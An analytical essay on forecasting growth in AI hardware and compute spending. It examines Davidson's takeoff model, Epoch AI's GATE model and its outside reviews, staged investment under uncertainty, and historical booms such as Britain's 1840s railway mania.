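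The two highest revenue figures, 18% and 29%, also come from periods of only two years. The longer periods give 6% and 14%. A forecast that applies 22% for a decade or more needs evidence that an industry can sustain that rate, and the revenue figures don't provide it.

The fab calculation has the weakest logic of the four. In Davidson's account, the staff of each existing fab help to build one more while training people to run it. But construction time alone doesn't determine the growth rate, because companies can build many fabs at once. What matters is how many new ones the industry can start for each one it has. If construction takes three years:

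- one new fab for every two existing ones gives growth of 14%
- one for one gives 23%
- two for one gives 37%

The number of new fabs per existing fab depends on the supply of engineers, production tools and money, which the calculation leaves out. A fab takes two to five years to build, so one started on the day of recognition adds nothing during that time, and early growth has to come from existing fabs and those already under construction. Davidson, however, applies the faster rate immediately.

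*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2 Transition Dynamics* estimates how fast the economy could expand after AI has automated all work, without relying on analogies. It uses input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other. In its model, people's consumption stays fixed, and each industry's growth is limited by its installed capacity and the needs of the other growing industries. Even when the economy reinvests everything it can, energy production, the slowest essential industry to expand, can't double in the first two years, which would require continuous growth of 35% a year. Computing uses only a small part of the world's energy, so chip production could outpace energy for a while. But if energy can't grow at 35% with unlimited AI labour, a rate above 40% for chips would be hard to sustain, which supports Davidson's upper bound.

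### The largest training run

The 22% is for all the world's chips. Spending on the largest training run grows faster for as long as the run's share of those chips is rising. In continuous rates:

growth in spending on the largest run = growth in chips worldwide + growth in the run's share of them

Davidson's central estimates are that global hardware spending grows at 22% and the largest run's share of it grows at 75%. Spending on the largest run therefore grows at 97% until its share reaches a limit, and at 22% afterwards.

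Davidson estimated how far the share of the world's compute used in a single training run could rise, using figures from Drew Lohn of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Lohn put the capacity of the world's separate graphics processors at about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP a year, or ten times that with the simpler processors in phones and other devices included. Davidson thinks a single run could use at most about 10% of a year's capacity, for example by occupying 30% of the world's compute for four months. The largest known run in July 2022 used about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the share could grow by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000.

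He expected most of that room for growth to be used up before transformative AI was widely recognised. By 2030 the stock of graphics processors might be five times as large, while spending on the largest run might rise 400-fold, from about $10 million to $4 billion. The largest run's share would then have grown 80-fold, with room to grow another 10 to 100 times.

His figures for the speed of the increase are inconsistent. In the detailed discussion he guesses that the share would grow tenfold every two years or so, a rate he gives as 110%, but the summary at the start of the same section gives 75%. In the version for Open Philanthropy, the share triples every year, which is 110%, but the stated rate is 72%, which would only double it. A tenfold increase takes about three years at 75% and about two at 110%. For a developer with a lot of room to expand, this discrepancy matters more in the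 first few years than the difference between 22% and 26% for the world's chips.

### Spending on hardware research

Hardware research spending funds the design of better chips rather than the production of more chips. When Davidson wrote, semiconductor companies spent about $70 billion a year on research, or roughly an eighth of their sales. He assumes that inflation-adjusted research spending would grow at a continuous rate of 17% a year once transformative AI was widely recognised, compared with about 5% before.

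Davidson chose 17% much as he chose 22%, by looking at other cases of rapid growth. US defence research grew 15% a year from 1950 to 1962, and civilian research grew up to 17% a year from 1950 to 1966. Space research grew 36% a year from 1954 to 1966, but from a small base. Among chip companies, research grew 19% a year at Nvidia from 2016 to 2021, 17% at ASML, the Dutch maker of the machines that print circuits onto chips, and only 4–5% at TSMC. Davidson chose a figure towards the top of the range because research would be very valuable by then. A company about to spend $1 trillion on a training run would gain from spending $500 billion to double the computation it gets per dollar. He also thinks there are enough capable people in finance, physics and materials science for the field to double every three or four years. He would be surprised by a rate below 8% or above 35%.

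The estimate of how research affects chips comes from past data. Between 2006 and 2022, cumulative research spending grew at 5.4% a year, while the FLOP per dollar of graphics processors grew at 28%. Dividing the second rate by the first gives 5.2, so each doubling of cumulative research spending went with 5.2 doublings of FLOP per dollar. If cumulative research spending grew at 17% a year, FLOP per dollar would grow at 5.2 × 17% = 88% a year, doubling about every nine months.

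That would be four times the contribution of making more chips, but it would take many years to reach, because cumulative research speeds up only slowly when yearly spending accelerates. In the Full Takeoff Model, returns also shrink as chips approach physical limits. Davidson worries that the model is too cautious here, since research budgets might jump once when transformative AI is recognised, then settle into steady growth. But he is unsure whether the field could use that much extra money well.

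### A rising share of world output

The Full Takeoff Model turns these rates into a simulation. According to *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, it combines economic models of automation with Ajeya Cotra's forecasting framework, which estimates the compute needed to train advanced AI by comparing it with biological systems such as the brain. In an appendix to his report, Davidson gives this equation for the stock of compute:

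compute next year = compute this year + gross world product × share spent on computing × FLOP per dollar

Davidson subtracts 3% for the normal growth of the world economy from his 22% growth rate for spending, because his model uses the growth rate of computing's share of world output. In Davidson's model, that share grows at 19% a year from recognition onwards until it reaches a ceiling of 10%.

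With the economy growing at 3%, it makes no difference whether the rate applies to spending or to its share of world output. In ten years the share grows 6.7-fold, the economy 1.35-fold and spending ninefold. The distinction matters if AI speeds up the economy. If world output grew at 10%, spending would grow at 29% and multiply 18-fold in ten years, even with the same growth in the share.

Davidson intends this. He assumes that when AI raises economic growth, chip production speeds up by the same number of percentage points as everything else. In a simplified version of his model, the addition is:

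extra growth from AI = 0.5 × fraction of cognitive tasks automated × growth of effective compute

The 0.5 is the share of world income he assigns to cognitive work. If effective compute grows at 100%, AI adds 5 percentage points when it has automated a tenth of tasks, so spending on chips grows at 27%. AI's contribution overtakes the original 22% when it has automated about 45% of tasks. In the full simulation this happens somewhat later, because the tasks AI can't yet do hold back the rest.

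Davidson considers this cautious, since he expects companies to apply AI to chip factories before most other things. But he also assumes that AI starts doing a task as soon as it is readily able to, and the external reviewer criticised the lack of any delay. Davidson expects only short delays in AI research and chip production, where there are fewer regulations and no wary customers. That is reasonable for the chip industry, but less convincing for the boost from economic growth, which also depends on shops, hospitals and offices adopting AI. If they adopt it slowly, the extra spending on chips will come later than in the simulation.

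The equation also treats all computing hardware as one stock, whether or not people use it for AI. Davidson lists this as a weakness. Switching factories from phone chips to AI chips would speed up AI without changing total production, but the equation can represent this only as a rise in the largest training run's share.

### The effect on the length of takeoff

Davidson's main result is an estimate of how long takeoff would last, which he defines as the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them. In his central scenario, developers need 10,000 times as much effective compute to get from the first to the second. His simplest calculation, which leaves out AI's own help, gives about eight years. A fuller simulation gives about 12 years with human investment alone and about five with AI's help. When Davidson and Epoch AI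 ran 10,000 simulations with varying assumptions, the median was about three years, and 80% of the results fell between 0.8 and 12.5 years.

The simplest calculation makes it easy to see what the 22% contributes. A tenfold rise in the largest run's share covers part of the 10,000-fold increase, and the remaining 1,000-fold has to come from more chips, better chips and better software. Together these grow at 92% in Davidson's central case. Changing only the growth in the number of chips gives:

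| Growth in number of chips | Combined growth | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 8.6 years |
| 22% | 92% | 7.5 years |
| 40% | 110% | 6.3 years |

Takeoff is a little over two years shorter at one end of Davidson's range than at the other. If AI's help speeds up each case by the same factor of about 2.5, the difference falls to about one year. The amount of extra compute needed matters far more. The same calculation would give a takeoff of 2.5 years if full automation took only 100 times as much effective compute as 20% automation, and 12.5 years if it took a million times as much.

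Davidson's ranking of the model's inputs fits this. The seven inputs he lists as most important for takeoff include the compute needed for full automation and the returns to software research, but not the growth of hardware spending. The ranking comes from changing one input at a time between a cautious and an aggressive value. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* calls this analysis "superficial". The reviewer pointed out that an input can look unimportant when all the others are at their central values but matter a great deal when they aren't. The growth in chips may be such an input, because it matters little while a developer can still multiply its share of the world's compute but much more once that share has reached its limit.

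The 10,000 simulations can't isolate the effect either, because Davidson built in a strong correlation between the growth of different kinds of AI investment. Runs with fast growth in chip spending also tend to have fast growth in research spending.

Hardware spending has a clearer effect on when full automation arrives. In Cotra's framework, spending on the largest training run doubles every 2.5 years until it reaches 1% of US output, and then grows only as fast as the economy. Davidson lets it rise faster and further, which brings full automation forward by about two years. Growth in the number of chips accounts for only part of those two years, because the largest run also uses a growing share of the world's chips.

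The reviewer did not criticise the 22% itself, but read only the summaries and a few other parts closely and skimmed the pages where Davidson derives the rate. The reviewer compared the project to forecasting the industrial revolution in 1750 without knowing about electricity or aircraft, and wanted more checks against reality, such as starting the model in 2012 and seeing how well it predicts the next ten years. Hardware spending alone could be tested in the same way, by estimating a growth rate using only the evidence available before some earlier boom and comparing it with what followed.

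### Profits and the decision to build

Davidson doesn't explain why companies would choose to invest at these rates, which he called a significant weakness when a reader asked about profits. For example, he said, AI companies might create a lot of value but keep too little of it to raise money for training runs much above $5 billion, even after many powerful people had recognised what AI could do. Demand would then limit spending, and the premise that production sets the limit would be false.

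Chipmakers also have to expect a profit before they build. Suppose a fab takes three years to build, costs $20 billion, and then earns $5 billion a year after running costs. Ignoring interest, it recovers its cost only if demand lasts at least four years after it opens, or seven years after construction starts. A manager who expects the boom to end in five years won't build it, however many customers are waiting today. If enough managers expected this, growth would be well below what is technically possible.

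This affects Davidson's lower bound more than his upper one. He rules out rates under 10% because they seem too low for a world that is trying its best to make chips. If chipmakers are still hedging against a collapse in demand, a rate under 10% would be less surprising. The upper bound depends on how complex chip production is, which stronger incentives would do less to change.

Epoch AI's later model, *GATE* (2025), addresses part of this problem by calculating the growth rate of spending rather than taking it as an input. In the model, investment depends on its expected returns, and expanding production quickly costs more than expanding it slowly.

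## Deriving spending from expected returns

A forecaster can estimate what automation would be worth and work out how much spending that value could justify, rather than assuming a growth rate for spending once transformative AI is widely recognised.

Workers around the world earn about $50 trillion a year. If extra spending today brought the automation of all their work forward by one year, from 11 years away to 10, the world would gain a year of machine labour worth about $50 trillion at that time. Discounted at 5% a year, that gain is worth $50 trillion ÷ 1.05¹⁰ ≈ $31 trillion today, so any extra spending below that amount would be worthwhile. If the spending instead brought automation forward from 21 years away to 20, the limit would be about $19 trillion.

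*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) gives the $50 trillion as the value at stake. Treating it as a year's gain assumes that the machines cost little to run and that their work is worth what people now earn for it. Another way to estimate the gain is to suppose that people keep working and AI doubles the labour supply. In a standard model where labour has a weight of 0.65, world output of $110 trillion a year then rises by 57%, or $63 trillion, even with no new buildings or machines.

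A private investor's limit could be much lower. An investor who expects to keep a tenth of the value, thinks there is an even chance that full automation will work, and wants a return of 15% a year would spend at most 0.1 × 0.5 × 50 ÷ 1.15¹⁰ = $0.6 trillion, a fiftieth of the world's limit. None of these assumptions is extreme, but together they bring the limit below the roughly $1 trillion that the world is spending on AI chips and data centres in 2026.

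Spending that continues for years also has to achieve more. If the world spent $25 trillion every year for ten years, the present value of the cost would be nearly $200 trillion at a 5% discount rate. To be worth it, the spending would have to bring full automation forward by about eight years, from 18 years away to 10. Whether it could do so depends on how much hardware the money buys and how much that hardware can automate. Epoch AI built the GATE model to estimate both.

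### The planner's choice

GATE has no companies or investors. A single imaginary planner controls all of the world's output and divides it to make people as well off as possible over the long run. According to *GATE*, the planner maximises:

∫ e^(−(β − g)t) × (c^(1−η) − 1) ÷ (1 − η) dt

Here c is consumption per person and t is time in years. The discount rate β is 5% a year by default, and g is population growth, 0.25% a year. The exponent η plays the same role as θ in the interest-rate formula. It is set at 1.45, which means that when consumption triples, an extra dollar is worth a fifth as much. If consumption per person had tripled by the time automation arrived, the $31 trillion gain in the first example would be worth about $6 trillion to the planner.

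Each year the planner divides output among five uses:

consumption + computing hardware + hardware research + software research + ordinary capital ≤ world output

Ordinary capital means everything else people build to produce more, such as roads, factories and offices. The default starting stock is $450 trillion and wears out at 6.5% a year, so maintaining it takes $29 trillion a year, or 27% of output, which is about all the world saves. If the planner spent 24% of output on AI and kept consumption unchanged, only 3% would remain for ordinary capital, which would shrink by almost 6% a year. In the model's results, much of the money for AI comes from ordinary capital.

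The planner can accept this because, in the default version, it knows from the first day that AI will eventually be able to do every task, which amounts to assuming that everyone already fully recognises AI's potential. The planner moves at once to the best level of spending, whereas Davidson assumes a rate at which spending grows. At his continuous rate of 22%, or about 25% a year, a 50-fold rise would take about 18 years.

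### The cost of expanding quickly

What stops the planner from buying all the hardware at once is the adjustment cost, the extra cost of expanding production quickly:

I_Q = Q ÷ (χ × a × H) × [(1 + a × I_q × H ÷ Q)^χ − 1]

I_Q is what the planner pays, and I_q is what the same hardware would cost at normal prices. Q is the existing stock of compute in FLOP per year, and H is the FLOP per year that a dollar buys at normal prices. The exponent χ, which is 4 by default, sets how steeply costs rise. The timescale a is two years, roughly how long a chip factory takes to build.

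If x is the hardware added in a year as a fraction of the existing stock, the default settings reduce the equation to:

actual cost ÷ normal cost = [(1 + 2x)⁴ − 1] ÷ 8x

GATE also assumes that 30% of the stock wears out each year, so the stock grows only if additions exceed that.

| Hardware added per year, as a share of the stock | Continuous growth of the stock | Average cost, as a multiple of normal | Cost of the last unit, as a multiple of normal |
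|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0% | 2.3 | 4.1 |
| 50% | 20% | 3.8 | 8 |
| 100% | 70% | 10 | 27 |
| 200% | 170% | 39 | 125 |

At high rates of expansion, most of the money covers rising costs rather than more hardware. Suppose the world adds 50% to its stock of hardware each year for $200 billion, GATE's starting figure for yearly compute spending. If spending rose 125-fold, to $25 trillion, the amount of hardware added would rise only 5.6-fold. A very large spending figure from GATE therefore implies a much smaller rise in the number of chips, which is what Davidson's 22% describes.

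The equation is an informed guess. Economists commonly use an exponent of 2 for ordinary capital, and Epoch AI chose 3 to 5 for compute because the compute supply chain is harder to expand. The equation also makes replacing worn-out hardware cost 2.3 times the normal price, even when the stock isn't growing.

Recent experience suggests that the default settings make costs rise too steeply, at least for AI chips. The stock of AI chips roughly tripled in 2025. The equation would put their average cost at about 18 times normal, yet the largest cloud companies' capital expenditure rose by only about 70%. This may be partly because chipmakers switched capacity from other products.

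The model's documentation is confusing about adjustment costs. To explain the timescale, Epoch AI uses an exponent of 2 and a timescale of one year, and writes that a planner who invests an amount equal to the whole existing capital stock loses about 70% of the investment to adjustment costs. But under the model's equation, about 73% of the investment becomes new capital and 27% is lost.

### From compute to automation and output

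The planner can use compute to train more capable models or to run existing ones. In the default settings, AI can do 10% of tasks at the start. Without extra compute per task, that share doesn't rise until training compute reaches about 10³⁰·⁵ effective FLOP. Each further tenfold increase automates another 15% of tasks, until AI can do all of them at 10³⁶·⁵. Running a model for longer on each task can substitute for up to about 300 times as much training, so the share starts to rise once the largest training run reaches about 10²⁸, which is 200 times the largest run at the start of the simulation.

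The planner therefore has to spend heavily before automation spreads. A small increase in training compute would not automate any more tasks, although more hardware would still let the planner run more AI workers on the first 10% of tasks. This gap between spending and further automation is one reason private investors, who need some income along the way, might behave very differently from the planner.

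AI workers then add to human labour on each task that AI can do. Tasks that only people can do limit the gains from automation, because GATE treats tasks as complements. A hospital with unlimited diagnosis, for example, still needs nurses. Suppose AI went from doing none of the world's tasks to doing a third of them in unlimited amounts. Under the default settings, and with no additional ordinary capital, world output would rise by 50% if displaced workers stayed idle and by 95% if they all moved to the remaining tasks. The planner spends part of the additional output on more compute, which automates more tasks and raises output again.

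Growth speeds up well before full automation. Potlogea and Ho report that growth can exceed 20% a year when AI has automated 30% of tasks, although exceeding 30% a year requires automating 50–70% of tasks.

In the podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, the economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin object that the model's curve linking compute to automation has little support, and that the model uses a single number for how well any task can replace any other. Nobody has measured, for example, how well trimming hedges can substitute for driving a bus. Fradkin adds that automating a task may be worth very little. Software now writes their podcast's transcripts, but without it the podcast would probably have no transcripts.

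His example is also a problem for the $50 trillion calculation, which values a task at what people now earn for it. Much of what AI does may be work that nobody would pay a person to do. That work has some value, but much less than a worker's wage.

### Reconciling the published results

Epoch AI's published figures for how much the world should invest in AI range from 10% to 24% of gross world product. They cover different kinds of spending and come from different versions of the model.

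| Published figure | What it covers | In dollars, if world output is $110 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10% (March 2025) | Compute supply, such as chip factories and data centres | More than $11 trillion |
| 20% (March 2025) | AI development in the default version, from the start | $22 trillion |
| 24% (June 2025) | First-year AI investment in the default version | $26 trillion |
| About 15% (June 2025) | First-year AI investment with a research wedge and investor uncertainty | $16.5 trillion |

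The launch post for *GATE* gives both the 10% and the 20% figures. It says investment in compute supply "may exceed" 10%, about 50 times what the world was then spending. That matches the model's starting figure of $200 billion, since 50 times that is $10 trillion, or 9% of output. The 20% is for AI development, which seems to be broader and to include research on chips and software. The two figures are compatible, since the post says only that spending may exceed 10%.

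The launch post equates 20% of world output with nearly $20 trillion, which implies total output of just under $100 trillion. The well-known figure of $25 trillion for 2025 comes from Potlogea and Ho and is close to their figure of 24%. The gap between 20% and 24% may reflect changes to the model or its settings between March and June.

Epoch AI doesn't treat any of these figures as a forecast. It calls the 20% unrealistic in the launch post, and its documentation describes the model's results as conditional on its assumptions. The default version also gives economic growth of 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely. Benzell and Fradkin put the odds at about one in a thousand, since almost every part of the world economy would have to speed up, including mining by hand in Africa and cleaning work in India.

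That growth forecast depends on the huge initial investment, which didn't happen. If the forecast fails, that would be evidence against GATE as a description of how people invest, but we would learn much less about what AI could do if they invested that much.

### Why actual investment is so much lower

The world is spending roughly $1 trillion in 2026, about a twenty-fifth of GATE's figure for 2025. Potlogea and Ho offer several explanations for the gap but say they can't tell which matters most.

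One possible explanation is that AI companies may keep only a small part of the value they create. GATE can model this with an optional setting, the research wedge, which makes research look less productive to the planner than it is. When Potlogea and Ho set the wedge to 10, first-year investment barely changed. They conclude that uncaptured returns can't be the whole explanation.

But the wedge is a weak test. It applies only to research, so the planner still counts the full benefit of every chip it buys. Its effect on research is also small, because the default settings give research spending steeply diminishing returns. Dividing that spending by 10 slows progress by only 28% (10^−0.14 ≈ 0.72). In the investor's calculation at the start of this section, keeping only a tenth of the value cut the limit tenfold because the reduction applied to everything AI earned. GATE hasn't tested that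 case, which AI companies may well face if competition pushes down their prices.

Uncertainty about how much AI can automate has a larger effect in the model. Potlogea and Ho had the planner assume a 50% chance that AI could never automate more than 30% of tasks and a 50% chance that it could automate everything. Together with the wedge, this lowered first-year investment from 24% of world output to about 15%. The effect is modest because even 30% automation is very valuable in GATE.

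As AI passes each supposed limit, the planner rules it out and becomes more confident. In the documentation's example, investors start with a 50% chance that automation stops at half of all tasks, 30% that it stops at four-fifths and 20% that it reaches all of them. Once AI passes the halfway point, the documentation divides the 50% equally between the other two possibilities, giving 55% and 45%. The GATE paper uses ordinary conditional probability, which gives 60% and 40%. A more serious limitation is that the most optimistic belief always turns out to be right, so investors in GATE can be too cautious but never lose money on a technology that stalls.

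Regulation and tax could also hold investment back. A government might reserve some jobs for people, such as judging court cases, or tax away unusually high profits from AI. Investors could cut back before such a law passes. If they expect the government to take four-fifths of a project's profit, they will value the project at a fifth of what it would otherwise be worth.

Robotics may be a larger problem. The planner assumes that software alone can replace every worker, but physical work such as laying bricks or changing a bandage also requires robots. The launch post links the unrealistic 20% to this assumption. If half of all pay were for physical work, automating only the other half would be worth less than $25 trillion a year, because the remaining physical tasks would limit output.

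Psychology may also play a part. Potlogea and Ho suggest that investors dislike bets whose odds they can't estimate, expect the future to resemble the past and copy one another. These habits could explain why few investors act on a possibility as unusual as full automation, but they can just as easily inflate a boom once investors see others buying.

The last explanation is that GATE is wrong in ways that investors can see. The model has no interest rates to compare with the market, but the formula from the bond research gives a rough figure. If consumption grew by 23% a year, as output does in GATE's default forecast for 2027, the real interest rate would be about 5% + 1.45 × 21% = 35%. The US 30-year real rate was 2.75% in March 2026, so bond investors don't expect GATE's default path.

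Potlogea and Ho still think the results are some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. This could be true even if every company invests sensibly, because a company that keeps a tenth of the value has no reason to spend as if it kept all of it. The rest of the world then loses whatever the additional spending would have brought. The size of the shortfall is much less certain, because almost all of the $25 trillion depends on assuming that the planner knows full automation is coming and that software is enough to achieve it.

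### The reviews by Golub and Greenblatt

Epoch AI published two outside reviews of the model, which criticise it from nearly opposite directions. The economist Ben Golub praises the model's treatment of hardware and software, particularly its distinction between better software, which improves every existing chip, and better hardware, which improves only new ones. His main concern about investment is that the planner's choice may differ greatly from the market outcome. The two would be the same if markets were complete and competitive, apart from the effect of research benefits that spill over to others. Real markets have taxes, subsidies and companies racing for a monopoly, which Golub recommends adding to the model.

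Such a race could push investment above the planner's level. If one winner takes most of the market, each company has a reason to spend more now to improve its chance of winning, even though much of that spending only offsets its rivals' spending. Golub also points out that companies don't pay for the harm AI might do, such as helping people make biological weapons or destabilising governments. Slower development might therefore be better for society, and it isn't obvious that the world does too little AI research. GATE leaves out these harms, so the investment it calculates is optimal only if they are small.

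Golub also has doubts about the production side. GATE holds fixed how well people and AI work together, but an AI system that starts as an assistant may later replace or supervise the person it helped. He also calls the assumptions about adjustment costs controversial, though he thinks writing them down gives people something definite to argue about.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks GATE's projections are far too conservative. Even its 95th-percentile scenario is much less aggressive than the one he considers most likely. He thinks GATE captures how AI revenue pays for more chip factories better than earlier models did, but he objects to what he calls "fatal assumptions", which in effect leave out AI that is much faster or more capable than people. Such AI might build factories far more quickly, or find a way to make computers without the present supply chain.

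His objection matters for hardware spending because the exponent and timescale in the adjustment-cost equation are fixed. If AI shortened the timescale from two years to six months, doubling the stock in a year would cost 2.0 times the normal price instead of 10 times. Total spending could then rise or fall, because the planner would pay less for each chip but want many more.

Potlogea and Ho accept that the model leaves out robotics, slow adoption and market power, which probably makes it too optimistic. They also accept that it leaves out technological progress outside AI and can't represent a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself without much more hardware or economic growth. These two omissions probably make it too cautious. Potlogea and Ho see the criticism from both sides as a reason to avoid extreme confidence either way.

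That is a fair conclusion about economic growth, where the omissions bias the estimate in opposite directions. It is less reassuring about investment in the first year. Robotics, slow adoption and doubts about profit all lower what an investor would spend that year, while faster software progress might matter only later, so there is no particular reason to expect the errors to cancel out.

To see how much the missing obstacles might matter, Potlogea and Ho ran a version of GATE with the wedge, investor uncertainty and displaced workers who can never move to another task. The simulated economy still grew 12% a year when AI had automated 40% of tasks, about as fast as the fastest-growing East Asian economies of the twentieth century. The case for large investment therefore holds without GATE's most optimistic settings, but it still requires AI to be able to automate that much.

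### Investing in steps

Real investors can also respond to uncertainty by starting small. In September 2025, Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* called GATE's $25 trillion figure dubious and argued that investors would expand in stages, perhaps tenfold at a time, checking the returns before each stage. Investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024.

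A hypothetical project shows why investors might prefer to invest in stages. Suppose AI pays off only after a $1 trillion investment, and the technology must pass three tests, each with a 70% chance of success. A company can spend the $1 trillion at once, or it can spend $10 billion, then $100 billion, then $1 trillion, stopping if a test fails. Each test result takes two years to arrive, and the company discounts future money at 10% a year.

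Spending everything at once breaks even if success is worth $2.9 trillion. Spending in stages breaks even at $1.7 trillion, because the company often finds out that the project has failed before it makes the largest payment. But spending in stages also delays success by four years. If success is worth more than about $5.5 trillion, the delay costs more than staging saves, so the company should spend everything at once.

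This helps explain why the planner and real investors behave so differently. The planner counts benefits of tens of trillions of dollars a year, so it would lose a lot by waiting. A company that expects to keep only a few trillion dollars in total would rather wait for evidence, even if it agrees with the planner about what AI will be able to do.

As investments grow, companies have to wait longer to see their results. Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year between planning a project and putting the resulting model to use, because companies that once rented chips now have to build data centres and may eventually need new chip factories. OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, and that amount was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that pace it would reach $1 trillion by around 2030, but Epoch AI expects the longer delays to push this back to about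 2035.

The size of the delay is uncertain, and the essay gives inconsistent figures. It gives "around a year" for each tenfold increase at the start, but later compares a possible four months with eight. If researchers found tests that predicted a model's earnings, investors might also learn about returns before the product was finished. Construction can sometimes be much faster than the typical one to two years. The AI company xAI finished its Colossus data centre in 122 days. A developer can also keep enlarging its training runs for a year or two by taking compute from other uses, even if its total compute grows more slowly.

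OpenAI's spending on compute hasn't slowed yet. The essay puts it at roughly $13 billion in mid-2025, and Brockman's figure for 2026 is $50 billion, nearly four times as much. Higher rental prices explain some of the increase, and most of it probably reflects decisions that OpenAI and its suppliers made before 2026. But a company pausing to check its returns would be unlikely to expand this quickly, unless it had already seen good enough returns from the previous stage to continue.

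## What earlier booms and mobilisations show

Investors and governments have several times become convinced that a technology deserved a large share of their resources. How quickly they then raised their spending is some guide to how quickly spending on computing hardware could grow. Private investors paid for most of the construction of Britain's railways in the 1840s, America's railways and electricity supply, and the telecommunications networks of the late 1990s. Governments paid for the weapons of the Second World War, the Manhattan Project to build the atomic bomb, and the Apollo Moon landings.

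In the table below, growth is the continuous growth rate of yearly spending, so 69% means spending doubled in a year. The peak share is one year's spending divided by the country's output that year.

| Episode | What set it off | Growth in the fastest years | Peak share of national output | Years from start to peak | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British railways | Economic recovery and good returns on earlier lines | 72% (1844–47) | 7.3% (1847) | 3 | Investment fell 70% by 1850 |
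| American railways | The first steam lines, around 1830 | 17% (1830–39, growth of the share) | 2.6% (1854); other estimates reach 6% | 24 | Repeated waves of building; depression from 1873 to 1879 |
| Electrification, 1920s | Cheaper power and a stock market boom | No comparable figure | No comparable figure | Peak in the late 1920s | The Great Depression |
| American telecommunications | Deregulation in 1996 and the spread of the internet | 19% (1995–2000) | 1.0–1.2% (2000) | 5 | A crash that left most new fibre unused |
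| American munitions | Germany's defeat of France in 1940 | 83% (1940–44) | About 19% (1944) | 4 | Cancelled contracts in 1945 |
| Manhattan Project | Fear of a German atomic bomb | About 100% (1943–44) | 0.4% (1944) | 2 | Lower spending, but a permanent weapons programme |
| Apollo | President Kennedy's pledge in 1961 | 57% (1961–64, all of NASA) | 0.4% (1966); 0.7% for all of NASA | 5 | Cuts from 1967, two years before the first landing |

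The Manhattan Project and Apollo, which people often cite as models of national effort, each took about 0.4% of American output in their peak years. In the largest private boom, British investors put about 18 times that share of British output into railways in 1847.

Electrification is hard to compare with the other booms because its costs were spread over power stations, cables, factory motors and household appliances, and over several decades. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, counts the "electrification exuberance" of the late 1920s among past investment booms in its *Annual Economic Report 2026*, but gives no figure for electrification's own share of output.

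### The British railway boom

Britain's railway companies raised almost all their money from private individuals, but they needed Parliament's permission to force landowners to sell. Promoters announced a line, collected deposits from shareholders, and submitted plans by 30 November for the next year's session. Parliament's approvals therefore give a yearly record of what investors hoped to build. *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (Odlyzko, 2010) reports that Parliament approved 91 miles of railway in 1843, 805 in 1844, 2,700 in 1845 and 4,538 in 1846. The figure fell to 1,354 in 1847 and was 8 in 1850.

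Spending followed approvals with a delay. It usually took about a year to start building an approved line and several more to finish it. Odlyzko's figures give this picture of the boom:

| Year | Railway investment (£ million) | Share of output | All other investment (£ million) | Miles in service | Revenue per mile (£) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1844 | 5.0 | 1.0% | 25 | 2,148 | 2,328 |
| 1845 | 13.1 | 2.4% | 33 | 2,441 | 2,499 |
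| 1846 | 30.0 | 5.2% | 39 | 3,036 | 2,470 |
| 1847 | 43.9 | 7.3% | 44 | 3,945 | 2,129 |
| 1848 | 33.1 | 5.7% | 38 | 5,345 | 1,833 |
| 1849 | 24.8 | 4.2% | 35 | 6,032 | 1,890 |
| 1850 | 13.1 | 2.5% | 34 | 6,621 | 1,918 |

Railway shares peaked in the summer of 1845 and had lost 64% of their value by the end of 1849, yet railway investment more than tripled in the two years after the peak. Shareholders had bought their shares on instalments, paying a small deposit at first and the rest when companies called for it as construction went on. Many who bought in 1845 were still paying in 1848.

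Companies also had a good reason to finish lines they regretted starting. Suppose a railway costs £1 million, the company has spent £700,000, and everyone now expects the finished line to be worth only £500,000. The project was a mistake, but the last £300,000 still buys something worth £500,000. Odlyzko explains the heavy spending of the late 1840s this way. Shareholders had lost their enthusiasm, but an unfinished line would have earned them nothing.

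Spending can be a misleading guide to when investors recognise transformative AI. British investment in 1847 mostly reflected what people had believed in 1845. Data-centre spending could likewise keep rising for a year or two after investors had changed their minds, and a forecaster who looked only at spending would miss the change.

Railway investment didn't displace other investment, at least while the boom lasted. Railways took half of all British investment in 1847, but other investment also rose, from £25 million in 1844 to £44 million in 1847. Total investment rose from 6% of output to nearly 15%. Some of the increase in pounds was inflation, since wholesale prices rose 20% over the same three years. Adjusting for it lowers the growth of railway investment from 72% to about 66%.

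The network grew far more slowly than spending. Miles in service rose at a continuous rate of 19% a year between 1844 and 1850, with the fastest growth, 30%, in 1848, a year after spending peaked. The network also grew at 19% a year from 1834 to 1850, through two booms and two crashes, making it one of the few expensive physical stocks to grow at close to Davidson's 22% for well over a decade. But it started at only 298 miles, and its growth fell to under 5% a year in the 1850s.

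Railway investors lost money because revenue grew too slowly. Between 1845 and 1850 the railways' yearly revenue doubled while the capital invested in them rose 2.8-fold, so revenue before running costs fell from £6.90 to £5.20 per £100 of capital. In *Charles Mackay's own extraordinary popular delusions and the Railway Mania* (2012), Odlyzko explains that the lines cost more to build and run than expected, and attracted less traffic. By the early 1850s, companies had built about 4,000 of the roughly 8,000 miles approved during the boom.

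Historians disagree about how foolish the investors were. Odlyzko argues that reliable figures available at the time showed there would not be enough traffic. *Myopic Rationality in a Mania* (Campbell, 2012) finds that share prices correctly reflected short-term changes in dividends, and that investors failed only to see further ahead. A chipmaker deciding whether to build a new factory is in a position closer to the one Campbell describes.

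An earlier railway boom, in the 1830s, had ended differently. Investment rose from £1.6 million in 1835 to £10.7 million in 1838, or 2.1% of output. Share prices collapsed early on, and many people decided the boom had been a mistake. But building continued, the lines made money, and by 1843–44 the investors had earned more than they would have on government bonds. A crash in share prices is therefore weak evidence about whether a technology will be profitable. The investors' success also helped persuade people to invest in the next boom.

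### Munitions in the Second World War

In 1946, Raymond Goldsmith, an economist who had worked at the US War Production Board, published estimates of how many weapons each of the main countries had made. He valued them all at 1944 American prices, which removes most of the effect of inflation.

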